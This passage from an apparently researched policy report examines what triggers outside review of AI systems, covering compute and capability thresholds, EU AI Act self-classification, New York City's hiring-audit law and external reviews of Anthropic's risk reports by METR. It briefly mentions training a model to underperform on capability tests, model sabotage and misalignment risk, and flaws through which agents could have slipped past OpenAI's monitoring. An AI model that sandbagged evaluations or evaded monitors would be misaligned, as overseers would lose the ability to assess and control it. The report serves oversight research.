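The first exception saves scarce reviewers for models with new risks. But the developer makes the comparison with the earlier model, so it partly decides for itself whether the exception applies. The second exception is realistic given the shortage of evaluators, though a developer could set a deadline so short or offer access so poor that nobody qualified would accept.

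Under the EU AI Act, a scientific panel of independent experts can also prompt a review by sending a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises frontier models. It can do so if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The Commission can then demand information or evaluate the model, and it can appoint independent experts to help, but it does not have to act on the alert. The panel's power is still useful because its members, like those of the NIH committee that chose gene-transfer trials for discussion until 2016, have no product to protect.

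*Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026) describes a different trigger in China. Since 2023, companies offering generative AI services with "public opinion properties" or a "capacity for social mobilization" have had to carry out security assessments and register their algorithms. This trigger depends on a service's potential influence on the public, partly because the Chinese system is also used to control information. It could cover a weak but popular chatbot and miss a powerful model that only a few laboratories use.

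### How the triggers compare

| Trigger | Can the developer predict it? | Does it fit the risk? | How could a developer avoid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, usually before training starts | Roughly | Stay just below the line and improve the model in other ways |
| Revenue | Mostly | Poorly | Delay selling products or give the model away |
| Measured capability | Only if officials publish the threshold | Well, if the tests are good | Train the model to do badly on the test |
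| Calendar | Yes | Poorly, because risk can change between reviews | Release a risky model just after a review |
| Official discretion | No | It depends on the official | Lobby the official |

Revenue is a poor measure of danger but a reasonable measure of who can afford a review. However, a revenue test misses rich companies with few sales. Suppose a start-up raises $20 billion from investors, spends it all on training and earns $40 million in three years. It would not be "large" under either the Illinois or the FRONTIER Act definition, so neither would require an outside audit. Both definitions do count affiliates' revenue, which at least stops an established company from avoiding an audit by moving its AI work into a small subsidiary.

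Capability is the trigger closest to lawmakers' concerns, but someone has to test a model to find out whether it needs a review. The executive order's classified test therefore screens models for review. It covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not trigger a review. The June dispute also showed that capability is hard to interpret, because a finding that alarmed officials looked routine to Anthropic after it compared other models.

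A trigger that leaves the decision to officials is the hardest to avoid by technical means, and it can cover dangers that nobody foresaw when writing the rules. But Anthropic could not have predicted the June order by reading a published standard.

All five triggers concern a single model or developer, but risk can also come from several models working together. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) gives the example of AI agents that share memory, call on one another and use outside tools. Each model might pass its own review even if the combination is dangerous.

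#### Later training and the compute line

Compute is easy to measure and predict, but De Mooy calls it "a screen, not a definition of risk". More efficient methods let developers build an equally capable model with fewer operations, and later training can add abilities with little extra compute.

The Illinois act and the FRONTIER Act partly address later training by counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as well as the first stage of training, towards the 10^26 total. However, a developer can still make a model much more capable without crossing that threshold.

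Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then uses another 1 × 10^25 to teach it to find software flaws. The total of 9 × 10^25 is still below the American threshold, although the model may now be much more dangerous. If the developer had started with 2 × 10^26, the model would already have been above the threshold, and further training could not make it cross again. Neither total includes the computation a model uses when it runs. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) instead defines frontier AI by capability, without a compute threshold.

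A second trigger, based on changes to the model, could help. Illinois requires a new public report when a developer substantially modifies a frontier model, but lets large developers describe in their own frameworks how they decide what is substantial. The FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department write the criteria instead. But its definition focuses on changes in how a developer deploys the model, such as adding a feature or releasing its weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), so it may not clearly cover training that makes the same product more capable.

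Thresholds also go out of date. The FRONTIER Act would have officials review its thresholds at least every two years, taking improvements in efficiency into account, but would only let them raise the thresholds. Raising them makes sense if ordinary models start to cross them. But if developers learn to build dangerous models with less compute, officials would have to ask Congress to lower them. The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold.

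### Secret tests and published thresholds

There is a good case for keeping test questions secret, because a developer that knew them could train a model to avoid the answers that would trigger a review. Publishing detailed results could also show attackers which models are most useful and which weaknesses the government has found.

Secrecy about the threshold is harder to justify. De Mooy points out that US export controls have long used published limits on things such as encryption key length and chip performance, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. Officials could likewise publish the kinds of cyber capability that trigger a review without publishing the test. A developer might aim just below a published threshold, but that would be harder without knowing the test questions.

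The executive order lets developers ask the government whether a model still in development is likely to be covered, and officials can share test results with them. But customers, competitors and members of Congress cannot check whether officials treat similar models alike. According to De Mooy, about 100 organisations had early access to models by August 2026, and the government had not published how it chose them. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could favour allies or delay a company for political reasons. It does not show that this has happened, but the secrecy makes it hard to find out.

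The government could publish the number of models it reviews, the length of the reviews and its decisions without revealing much to an attacker. But soon after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models.

### When the reviewer misses the deadline

Executive Order 14409 does not specify what happens if the government needs more than 30 days. Since participation is voluntary, a developer can in theory release its model anyway. De Mooy notes that the GPT-5.6 case left it unclear when the period starts, when the government can extend it, and what happens when it ends.

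Under OpenAI's June 2026 proposal, CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release, but it could only recommend changes. If it did not finish in time, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan objects that this requirement would be weakest when CAISI was busiest, and suggests a time-limited extension instead.

How often this would matter depends on CAISI's capacity. If five developers each released a model every two months, CAISI would have to evaluate 30 models a year. It had completed more than 40 evaluations in total by May 2026, according to Carvao, so 30 a year is plausible, but compulsory reviews might need to be more thorough. Khan expects a shortage of expert staff to be a bigger constraint than computing power.

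De Mooy would also allow release when the time for review runs out, unless the government invokes a specific legal power and explains why. This prevents officials from blocking a model by doing nothing. The proposal is compatible with Khan's suggestion if the law allows one short extension with published reasons. The case for an extension is strongest when a developer plans to release a model's weights, because it cannot recall downloaded copies. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, as Anthropic did in June.

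Developers can release a model without waiting for the audits in Illinois or the assessments in the FRONTIER Act. This avoids holding up harmless models, but people could use a dangerous one for months before the next scheduled report. Under the federal bill, a very large developer that failed to hire an IVO could be fined up to $1 million a day, and an IVO that neglected its duties could lose its licence.

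## Triggers based on what an AI system is used for

A model's training compute is the same whether a company uses it to draft emails or to reject job applicants. Some lawmakers have therefore based triggers on use, listing purposes for which a mistake could seriously harm someone. Anyone who builds or uses an AI system for a listed purpose takes on extra duties, sometimes including an outside check.

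Triggers based on use are harder to apply than a compute threshold because they require more judgment than counting arithmetic operations. For example, someone has to decide whether software "substantially" assists a hiring manager, and the company's own staff know most about that. Most of these rules therefore rely on companies to classify their own systems. The EU's AI Act is the most ambitious example, but its rules for high-risk uses do not apply until December 2027. The best evidence so far comes from a much narrower New York City law on hiring software.

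### The EU's list of high-risk uses

The AI Act classes a system as high-risk in two situations. In the first, its intended purpose appears in a list of uses in eight areas. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, the list includes

- biometrics, such as identifying people at a distance or recognising their emotions,
- safety components in road traffic, digital infrastructure, and water, gas, heating or electricity supply,
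- school and university admissions, grading, and monitoring students for cheating,
- filtering job applications, deciding on promotions and monitoring workers,
- credit scores, eligibility for public benefits, prices for life and health insurance, and the handling of emergency calls,
- some police uses, such as judging how reliable evidence is,
- some uses in migration and border control, such as helping to examine asylum claims, and
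- helping judges apply the law, or influencing how people vote.

Some of the list's boundaries are precise enough that a company can often tell in advance whether its product is included. The list covers credit scoring but not financial fraud detection, and its insurance entry covers only life and health policies.

In the second situation, the AI system is a safety component of a product, or is itself a product, that needs an outside check under certain EU product laws. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus, narrowed this category. Software used only for convenience, efficiency or quality control unrelated to safety does not count as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger someone. According to the preamble, the provider determines whether the system is intended to perform a safety function.

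### Who checks a high-risk system

Before selling a high-risk AI system, the provider must show that the system meets the EU AI Act's requirements, a step called a conformity assessment. In most cases the provider does this assessment alone, as the European Commission's *Article 43* sets out.

| Type of high-risk system | Who carries out the assessment |
|---|---|
| Listed uses in the seven areas other than biometrics | The provider |
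| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied official technical standards | The provider, or a notified body if the provider prefers |
| Biometrics, if such standards are missing or the provider has not fully applied them | A notified body |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the product law requires, which may be a notified body |

The "high-risk" label triggers many duties, but these rarely include external review. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants, scoring borrowers or assessing asylum claims can therefore meet all its duties without any outsider examining the software.

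Biometrics is the only listed area in which the act can require an outside assessor, and that requirement may apply to fewer providers over time. Europe's standards bodies are behind schedule, and without standards or an official substitute for them, a provider of biometric systems must use an outside assessor known as a notified body. Once the standards exist, a provider that follows them in full can assess itself. A provider that uses a notified body can choose which one, as makers of medical devices do, unless the system is for the police or for immigration or asylum authorities, in which case a public regulator assesses it.

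Under the omnibus, adding an AI safety component to a product does not by itself oblige the manufacturer to use a notified body. If the product law lets manufacturers assess their own products when they follow standards, they keep that option as long as they also follow standards covering the AI requirements. The omnibus also moved machinery out of the main system. The European Commission must write AI requirements into the separate machinery law, and they must apply by August 2028.

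The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas without a new law, but it must consider how well providers' own checks prevent harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. This condition is sensible, but someone has to collect the evidence, and providers' records of their own checks can't show what an outside assessor would have found. The Commission could arrange outside assessments of a random sample of self-assessed systems and compare the results with the providers' own.

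A provider also has to repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, even if it does not plan to sell the modified system to anyone new. If a system keeps learning after its release, changes the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes a similar trigger for US government agencies. If an update to an AI system amounts to amending the rule the system applies, the agency would have to go through a new procedure, as it would if it amended the rule itself.

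### The exemption that a provider can claim for itself

A system on the list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Under the European Commission's *Article 6*, the provider can claim this exemption if the system is intended to do at least one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task,
- improve the result of work that a human has already finished,
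- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a human properly reviews it, or
- prepare for an assessment that someone else will make.

The Commission's draft guidelines give turning unstructured data into structured data as one example of a narrow procedural task, according to the law firm Freshfields. A program that copies applicants' qualifications into a spreadsheet might therefore be exempt, even though recruitment is on the list.

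The exemption never covers a system that profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting how well they will work or whether they are reliable. Software that scores job applicants does this, so its provider cannot claim the exemption by describing the score as preparation for a human decision. Disputes are more likely over tools that summarise or sort information about people when it is unclear whether this counts as evaluating them.

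Under the draft guidelines, a provider also cannot avoid the high-risk category by using disclaimers or describing its product narrowly, according to the law firm Gowling WLG. Another firm, Addleshaw Goddard, reports that having a human involved does not change whether a system's purpose is on the list.

A provider doesn't need anyone's approval to claim the exemption. It writes down its reasoning before it sells the system, enters the system in an EU database and gives the reasoning to a national authority on request. An authority with sufficient reason to doubt the claim can evaluate the system and order the provider to comply, as the European Commission's *Article 80* explains.

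An authority can fine a provider that misses the compliance deadline, or one that it can show misclassified the system to avoid the rules. The article does not provide for a fine if the provider complies on time and the authority cannot establish its motive. A provider that expects one chance to correct its classification without a fine has little reason to resolve a doubtful case against itself.

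Registration has a similar limit, because it applies only to a provider that accepts that its system is on the list but claims the exemption. A provider that decides its system is not on the list registers nothing. A dishonest company would therefore say that its system is not on the list, and an honest one that had misread the list might say the same.

### What the digital omnibus changed

The Commission proposed the omnibus in November 2025. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a text in May 2026, and it has been in force since 27 July. It mainly postponed the rules on high-risk systems, because the technical standards and many of the national authorities were not ready.

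| Systems | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are also exempt, unless the provider later makes significant changes to their design. According to the omnibus's preamble, one lawfully sold unit is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. A company that starts selling a tool for screening job applicants in November 2027 could therefore still sell the unchanged tool to new customers in 2030 without any conformity assessment. Most AI products change often, so the exemption may not last long, but it gives companies a reason to release products early and describe later changes as minor. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have to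 comply by August 2030 in any case.

The Commission had also wanted to stop requiring providers to register systems they had themselves exempted. Parliament and the member states reinstated the requirement, according to A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), but the final text asks for less information. Providers no longer have to submit a short summary of their grounds for claiming the exemption or name the countries where the system is on sale, as a comparison with the earlier list in Statewatch's *Annex II* shows. They must still state which of the four conditions they rely on.

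Keeping the register was more important than keeping the summaries. The FDA's experience with its one-sentence reasons for skipping a committee suggests that many of the summaries would have become stock phrases, and national authorities can still demand the full reasoning. But they need a list of the systems that have claimed exemptions to know whom to ask. Removing the countries was a worse idea than removing the summaries, because it makes exempted systems harder for an authority to find on its own market.

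### Other ways to classify a use

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making uses a score to determine when a system needs peer review. Before a federal department uses software to make or help make decisions about people, it fills in a questionnaire on matters such as how the decisions affect their rights and how long the effects would last. The resulting score places the system in one of four levels, from little impact to very high impact. Peer review is mandatory from level II, which starts just above 25 percent of the maximum score. The reviewer can be a university researcher, but can also be an expert from another government body or a contractor the department pays.

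A score makes systems easier to compare, and the department has to publish its results. But the department answers the questions itself, and it can lower its score by reporting enough measures to reduce the risk. For example, a system with an initial score of 28 percent could drop to level I and avoid peer review. Some of those measures may make the system safer, but nobody independent checks them when they remove the need for a reviewer.

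US agencies also classify their own uses of AI. According to figures that Caputo cites, they labelled 445 of the 3,611 uses in their 2025 inventory (12 percent) "high-impact", so self-classification does not always leave the category almost empty. Agencies may be more willing than companies to apply such a label because they have no product to sell. But the figures do not show how many of the other 3,166 uses should also have been labelled high-impact.

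South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires operators to consider whether their systems are "high-impact", a category that includes certain uses in healthcare, hiring and lending. An operator that is unsure can ask the science ministry to confirm the classification, and the ministry can consult outside experts. An official answer helps a careful company and, if the ministry publishes its reasoning, other companies with similar products. However, asking is optional, so a company that would rather not get an official answer can rely on its own reading.

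Article 36 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires an organisation to consult the data protection authority before it processes personal data if its own impact assessment shows that a high risk remains after safeguards. The authority then has up to eight weeks to give written advice, or 14 in complex cases, and it can forbid the processing. An organisation that concludes its safeguards are good enough does not have to consult anyone, so risks that it misses or understates can go unreviewed, as under any rule that relies on self-reporting.

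In the United States, the FDA decides whether outside experts review a medical AI product. Its public list of AI-enabled devices passed 1,000 entries in 2025, and nearly all reached the market by a route in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. These applications seldom go to an advisory committee. MelaFind, which used software to help dermatologists judge whether a mole might be melanoma, did go before a panel. It took the more demanding route for high-risk devices, and the panel split almost evenly in 2010. The FDA has since set up a committee on digital health, but its first meeting, in November 2024, dealt with generative AI devices in general. FDA staff still examine individual products, so a manufacturer cannot avoid all scrutiny by classifying its own product. It is unclear whether an equivalence test designed for ordinary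 devices identifies the AI products that staff find hard to judge.

### New York City's hiring law

Local Law 144 is the fullest test so far of what companies do when they decide for themselves whether they need an outside review. It forbids employers to use an "automated employment decision tool" unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year (Mayuga, 2025). An independent auditor must do the audit, and the employer must publish the results and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

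The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, then divides each group's rate by the highest rate. If a tool selects 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Under a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination.

#### The definition

The city council first considered a law that would have covered most such tools. The final version covers only those that "substantially assist or replace" human decisions, according to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection then wrote rules to explain the phrase. It revised them after public hearings and began enforcement on 5 July 2023, CIO Dive reported. The final rules cover a tool if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output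 more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

An employer that gives a software score 40 percent of the weight in a hiring decision, an interview 30 percent and a work sample 30 percent needs an audit. It can avoid the audit by cutting the software's weight to 33 percent and raising the interview's to 34, although the same applicants will probably get the jobs. The weights are also internal to the company, and a busy manager may follow the score regardless of the official weights. The law firm Fisher Phillips notes that employers can properly say the law does not cover them as long as human managers keep the predominant role.

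#### What researchers found

Few companies published results. In September 2023, two months after enforcement began, Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law* found results from five companies, using tips from lawyers and auditors.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about a tool. Consumer Reports' *New Research* counts 14 audit reports among 267 employers. Both counts come to about one audit report for every 20 employers.

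The other 95 percent did not necessarily break the law. An employer with no audit might not use such a tool, might give it too little weight to be covered, or might be ignoring the law. The researchers could not tell these cases apart from outside, and they coined the term "null compliance" for the result. The 18 audits would mean 90 percent compliance if only 20 of the 391 employers used a covered tool, but 9 percent if 200 did.

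A later, wider search had similar results. Gerchick et al. (2025) collected every public audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for about 2 percent of the Fortune 500. An industry report they cite found that more than 98 percent of these companies use hiring software. Much of that software only stores and tracks applications, and some of the companies may not hire in New York, so the true shortfall in audits is smaller than the gap between those two figures. Still, it would be surprising if only 2 percent of these companies used a tool that the law covers.

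The published results were also suspiciously good. Nearly all the audits in *Null Compliance* reported ratios above 0.8. Consumer Reports mentions other research suggesting that many hiring tools fall below 0.8, and the researchers inferred that employers were more likely to publish favourable audits. An unfavourable audit could help a rejected applicant sue, so a lawyer might advise that breaking Local Law 144 was the smaller risk. Self-classification can therefore reduce the number of published audits and also skew their results, so that a reader who saw only those audits would conclude that hiring software is mostly fair.

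Some employers stopped using the tools even though the city was hardly enforcing the law, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). That may have protected some applicants from biased software, but it may also have sent them back to human screeners, whose bias the law does not require anyone to measure.

#### The state's audit of enforcement

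In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a review of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

New York City examined 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a technology vendor's summary. Some of those might have turned out to be harmless on a closer look. But both teams reviewed the same companies, so most of the difference must come from how carefully they looked or how strictly they read the law.

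The city otherwise relied on complaints, and it received two in two years. When the auditors made 12 test calls to the city's helpline about the law, staff sent only three of them to the right place. Better call handling would help, but the main problem is lack of notice. The comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says that applicants often do not know that an AI tool has screened them. Complaints are least likely when an employer wrongly decides that it is outside the law, because it then posts no notice and applicants have no reason to complain.

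The fines start at $500 and can reach $1,500 a day, according to AI Audits USA. At that rate, a year of unaudited use could cost an employer about $546,000, which is enough to make an audit worthwhile if the city is likely to find out. If the chance of being caught is one in 1,000, the expected fine is $546. The actual chance is unknown, but there were two complaints in two years, so it was probably very small.

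The city agency agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including written procedures and more reviews that don't depend on a complaint. State lawmakers have proposed bills that would close the gap in the definition and let applicants sue employers and the companies that make and sell the tools. A right to sue would help only if applicants could find out that a tool had assessed them.

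### Which checks on self-classification work

New York's experience suggests that when the party facing review decides whether the rule applies, few cases reach a reviewer and outsiders cannot tell whether that number is too low. New York could have avoided much of this by covering any tool that scores or ranks applicants, whatever weight the employer gives the score. An outsider can check whether a tool produces a score much more easily than how heavily a manager relies on it. The EU's rule that profiling always counts as high-risk has the same advantage.

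Among the possible checks, inspections that do not depend on complaints have the most evidence behind them. The state's auditors reviewed the same 32 companies as the city and found many more potential problems. In the experiments described earlier, random safety inspections reduced injuries in California, and a package of changes that included random rechecks made pollution auditors in Gujarat more honest. The city's own reviews show that inspectors need to be competent, and they also need to visit companies whether or not those companies have published an audit.

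The evidence on penalties is weaker. New York combined modest fines with almost no enforcement, so its results cannot show what larger fines would do. In Gujarat, extra inspections achieved little when most plants expected no punishment, which suggests that inspections and penalties work only in combination. The EU's requirement to prove a provider's motive could likewise lead providers to expect no punishment. A fixed fine for any serious misclassification, with a discount for providers that report their own mistakes, would be easier to enforce.

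Registration of exemptions is untested. The EU's database will be the first large trial, and results are unlikely before 2028. New York did not require employers to tell anyone when they decided that its law did not cover them. Inspectors cannot tell from a register whether an exemption is justified, but they can use it to select a sample to check. A complete register would have to include systems that providers consider close to a listed use but outside it, and lawmakers would need to define "close" carefully.

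New York could find out how much its low numbers matter without changing the definition. If the city had the power to require answers, it could ask 200 randomly chosen employers which software they use in hiring and how they weigh the results. It could then estimate the share of employers using covered tools to within about seven percentage points. If that share were close to 5 percent, most employers without an audit would have been right that they did not need one.

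## When AI developers call in outside reviewers

New York employers decide for themselves whether the city's hiring law covers them. Developers of frontier models have even more freedom, because they usually also write the rule on when outsiders should examine their work. Legal duties to hire auditors are only starting to appear, so most external reviews of frontier models have happened because a company promised them in a safety policy or invited outside reviewers.

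### What the companies promise

Twelve AI companies published safety frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. A company that copied the best practice on each criterion from its competitors would reach 54 percent, so most of the companies could promise far more by adopting commitments their competitors have already made.

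The wording of the frameworks matters more for referral than their total scores. Most companies qualify important steps, including a pause in development, with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", and it is often unclear who has the final say. A company can hardly break a promise to act "as appropriate" when it also decides what is appropriate. Seven of the twelve companies also scored zero on internal audit, and some had loosened earlier commitments without explaining why.

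These scores measure documents, and a company can do more than its document requires or change the document. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and has revised it several times since.

### Anthropic's trigger

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, contains a mandatory trigger for external review. Every three to six months, the company publishes a risk report on its models, which explains why it believes their benefits justify their risks. At least one outside organisation must review the report if both of these conditions hold:

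- The report covers a "highly capable" model.
- Anthropic has redacted so much from the public version that readers could not meaningfully judge its conclusions.

A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed and the automation of research is a plausible cause. This definition is narrow, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but was a mediocre AI researcher, would not make a review compulsory.

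| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Whether a model is highly capable | Anthropic |
| Whether the redactions are significant | The chief executive, the responsible scaling officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust; any one of them is enough |
| Whether to hold a review that the policy does not require | Anthropic's management, or the trust, which can insist on one |
| Who the reviewers are | Anthropic, after consulting the board and with the trust's approval |
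| Whether development and deployment go ahead | Normally the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer |

The trust is separate from Anthropic's management and helps choose the company's board. It gained its powers over external review in April 2026, according to Anthropic's (2026) change log. These powers are the policy's best protection against executives avoiding review, because the trust can call for one they would rather not have.

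The policy does not let anyone waive a required review. But Anthropic would not need a waiver, since a review is required only after the company itself concludes that a model has crossed the threshold. The board can also change the policy after consulting the trust.

Reviewers must have experience testing for dangerous capabilities and must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The policy also rules out reviewers who are relatives, partners or housemates of the company's staff.

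The reviewers receive the report within a week of when the board and the trust receive it. By then the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer have normally approved it, and the publicly deployed models it covers are already in use. Anthropic asks for the reviewers' public comments within 30 days. The required review is therefore a check on the company's reasoning, and a model does not have to pass it before release. Anthropic says it will try to have future reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report.

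### What outside reviews have changed

Anthropic has invited outside reviews well before its trigger required any. Most of the public evidence on these reviews comes from METR, and it shows that they have affected the text of Anthropic's reports more than its releases.

In October 2025, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* examined Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own. Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions, and METR judged the redactions justified. Both organisations revised their documents during the review.

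The following spring, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, the version of 11 February and a revision it received on 3 March. It agreed that the risk was very low. One reason it gave in its full review (2026) was that the model had already been public for weeks. That is reasonable evidence about the risk, but it also means the review came too late to affect the release.

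METR was more critical in May. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's report did not adequately support this claim, even after Anthropic had answered more than two dozen questions and shared non-public evidence. METR (2026) wrote that it expected Anthropic to update the public report, but an expected update is weaker evidence of influence than the revised text METR had in March.

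METR also tested Claude Mythos 5 before its release in June. It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks through an API, which let it send prompts and read the answers (METR, 2026). Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had previously tested could solve. The tasks were too easy to show the limit of the model's abilities, and METR said it would need to develop harder ones. Based partly on past trends and a little information from Anthropic, METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

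METR published that summary on the day Anthropic released the model, and its other assessments of Anthropic's models came after their release. Anthropic may have changed something earlier in response to private results, but outsiders cannot tell. A developer could show whether the results changed its plans by recording its planned release date and safeguards before the testers report, as a regulator could record its provisional decisions.

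*Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two safety non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several flaws. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the reviewers have not checked the fixes.

### METR's review of the misalignment report

The most informative review concerned misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "very low" but raised its rating to "low" in August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR assessed whether "low" was right for the models Anthropic had in July.

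Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the rating with eight claims, most of which concern one of three things:

- **Ability.** The models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly.
- **Inclination.** They are very unlikely to have severe harmful aims that show up across most situations without Anthropic having noticed.
- **Safeguards.** If a model does misbehave in particular situations, monitoring and other controls will probably prevent a catastrophe.

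*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's assessment on 20 October. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication and redact any part of the review, but it made no redactions. METR made small changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but kept all its conclusions.

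METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

A study of alignment rates would record this review as agreement, even though METR accepted the rating but rejected much of the case for it. Good safeguards might keep working on a stronger model, whereas a model's limited ability protects people only until the developer builds a more capable one. METR's agreement about the July models is therefore poor evidence about their successors.

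The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. After seeing them, METR believed the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic's condition about redactions is meant to address this problem. But under the mandatory trigger, significant redactions require review only if the model is also highly capable. METR's experience is a reason to require review when either condition is met.

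A reviewer who works from a company's own report will miss whatever the company has missed. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that for eleven months its filters for blocking help with biological weapons had not covered a large set of contractors' chats. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier. An outside reviewer would need access to the systems themselves to find such a gap.

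### A threshold at a factor of two

METR had much deeper access for its next assessment, which tested how well Anthropic could tell whether its models were near the threshold for automated research. Anthropic had already written in February 2026 that ruling out an earlier version of the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

The public risk report in August said AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version expressed less certainty. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less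 than two".

On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's "early warning threshold".

Anthropic's policy also uses a doubling in the pace of AI progress to define the models that can make external review compulsory, but nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough to distinguish a speed-up of 1.97 from one of 2. A company near the threshold can therefore honestly choose the reading that leaves it with fewer duties. Anthropic did not use this doubt to avoid scrutiny, since it gave METR the private report and a large amount of other data. A developer that wanted to avoid a review could have simply concluded that it had not yet reached the threshold. A lower threshold, such as a speed-up of 1.5,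 would bring in reviewers while it was still unclear whether the pace had doubled.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier AI company to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and committed Anthropic to doing so immediately. The evaluators would check whether a company followed its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks.

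The arrangement began in October with a team from METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. Anthropic had by then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The journalist Akinai Kanehiro (2026) reported that six METR staff received company hardware, desks and nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, although it could have vetoed publication of the misalignment review.

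OpenAI's monitoring review that summer was similar but smaller. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to the company for three weeks. The two researchers could read internal code, and they interviewed about a dozen staff.

#### Can METR act as a check?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too little independence, too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke.

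The objection about authority is correct. Anthropic can end METR's access, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its regulators. Until a law protects that access, the main deterrent is that ending it would embarrass Anthropic.

Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Accountants who audit a company face stricter rules. Anthropic's policy excludes housemates and romantic partners but not friends or people who work in the same building. However, METR publicly rejected Anthropic's reasoning in May and criticised it again in October, which a reviewer under the company's influence would be unlikely to do. Readers cannot tell from those reviews whether METR would have been harsher without the ties.

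Six people were between 12 and 29 percent of METR's staff, based on the January 2026 figures given earlier. If five developers each wanted a team of that size, they would need 30 people, possibly more than METR employed at the time.

#### Who gets to see the evidence

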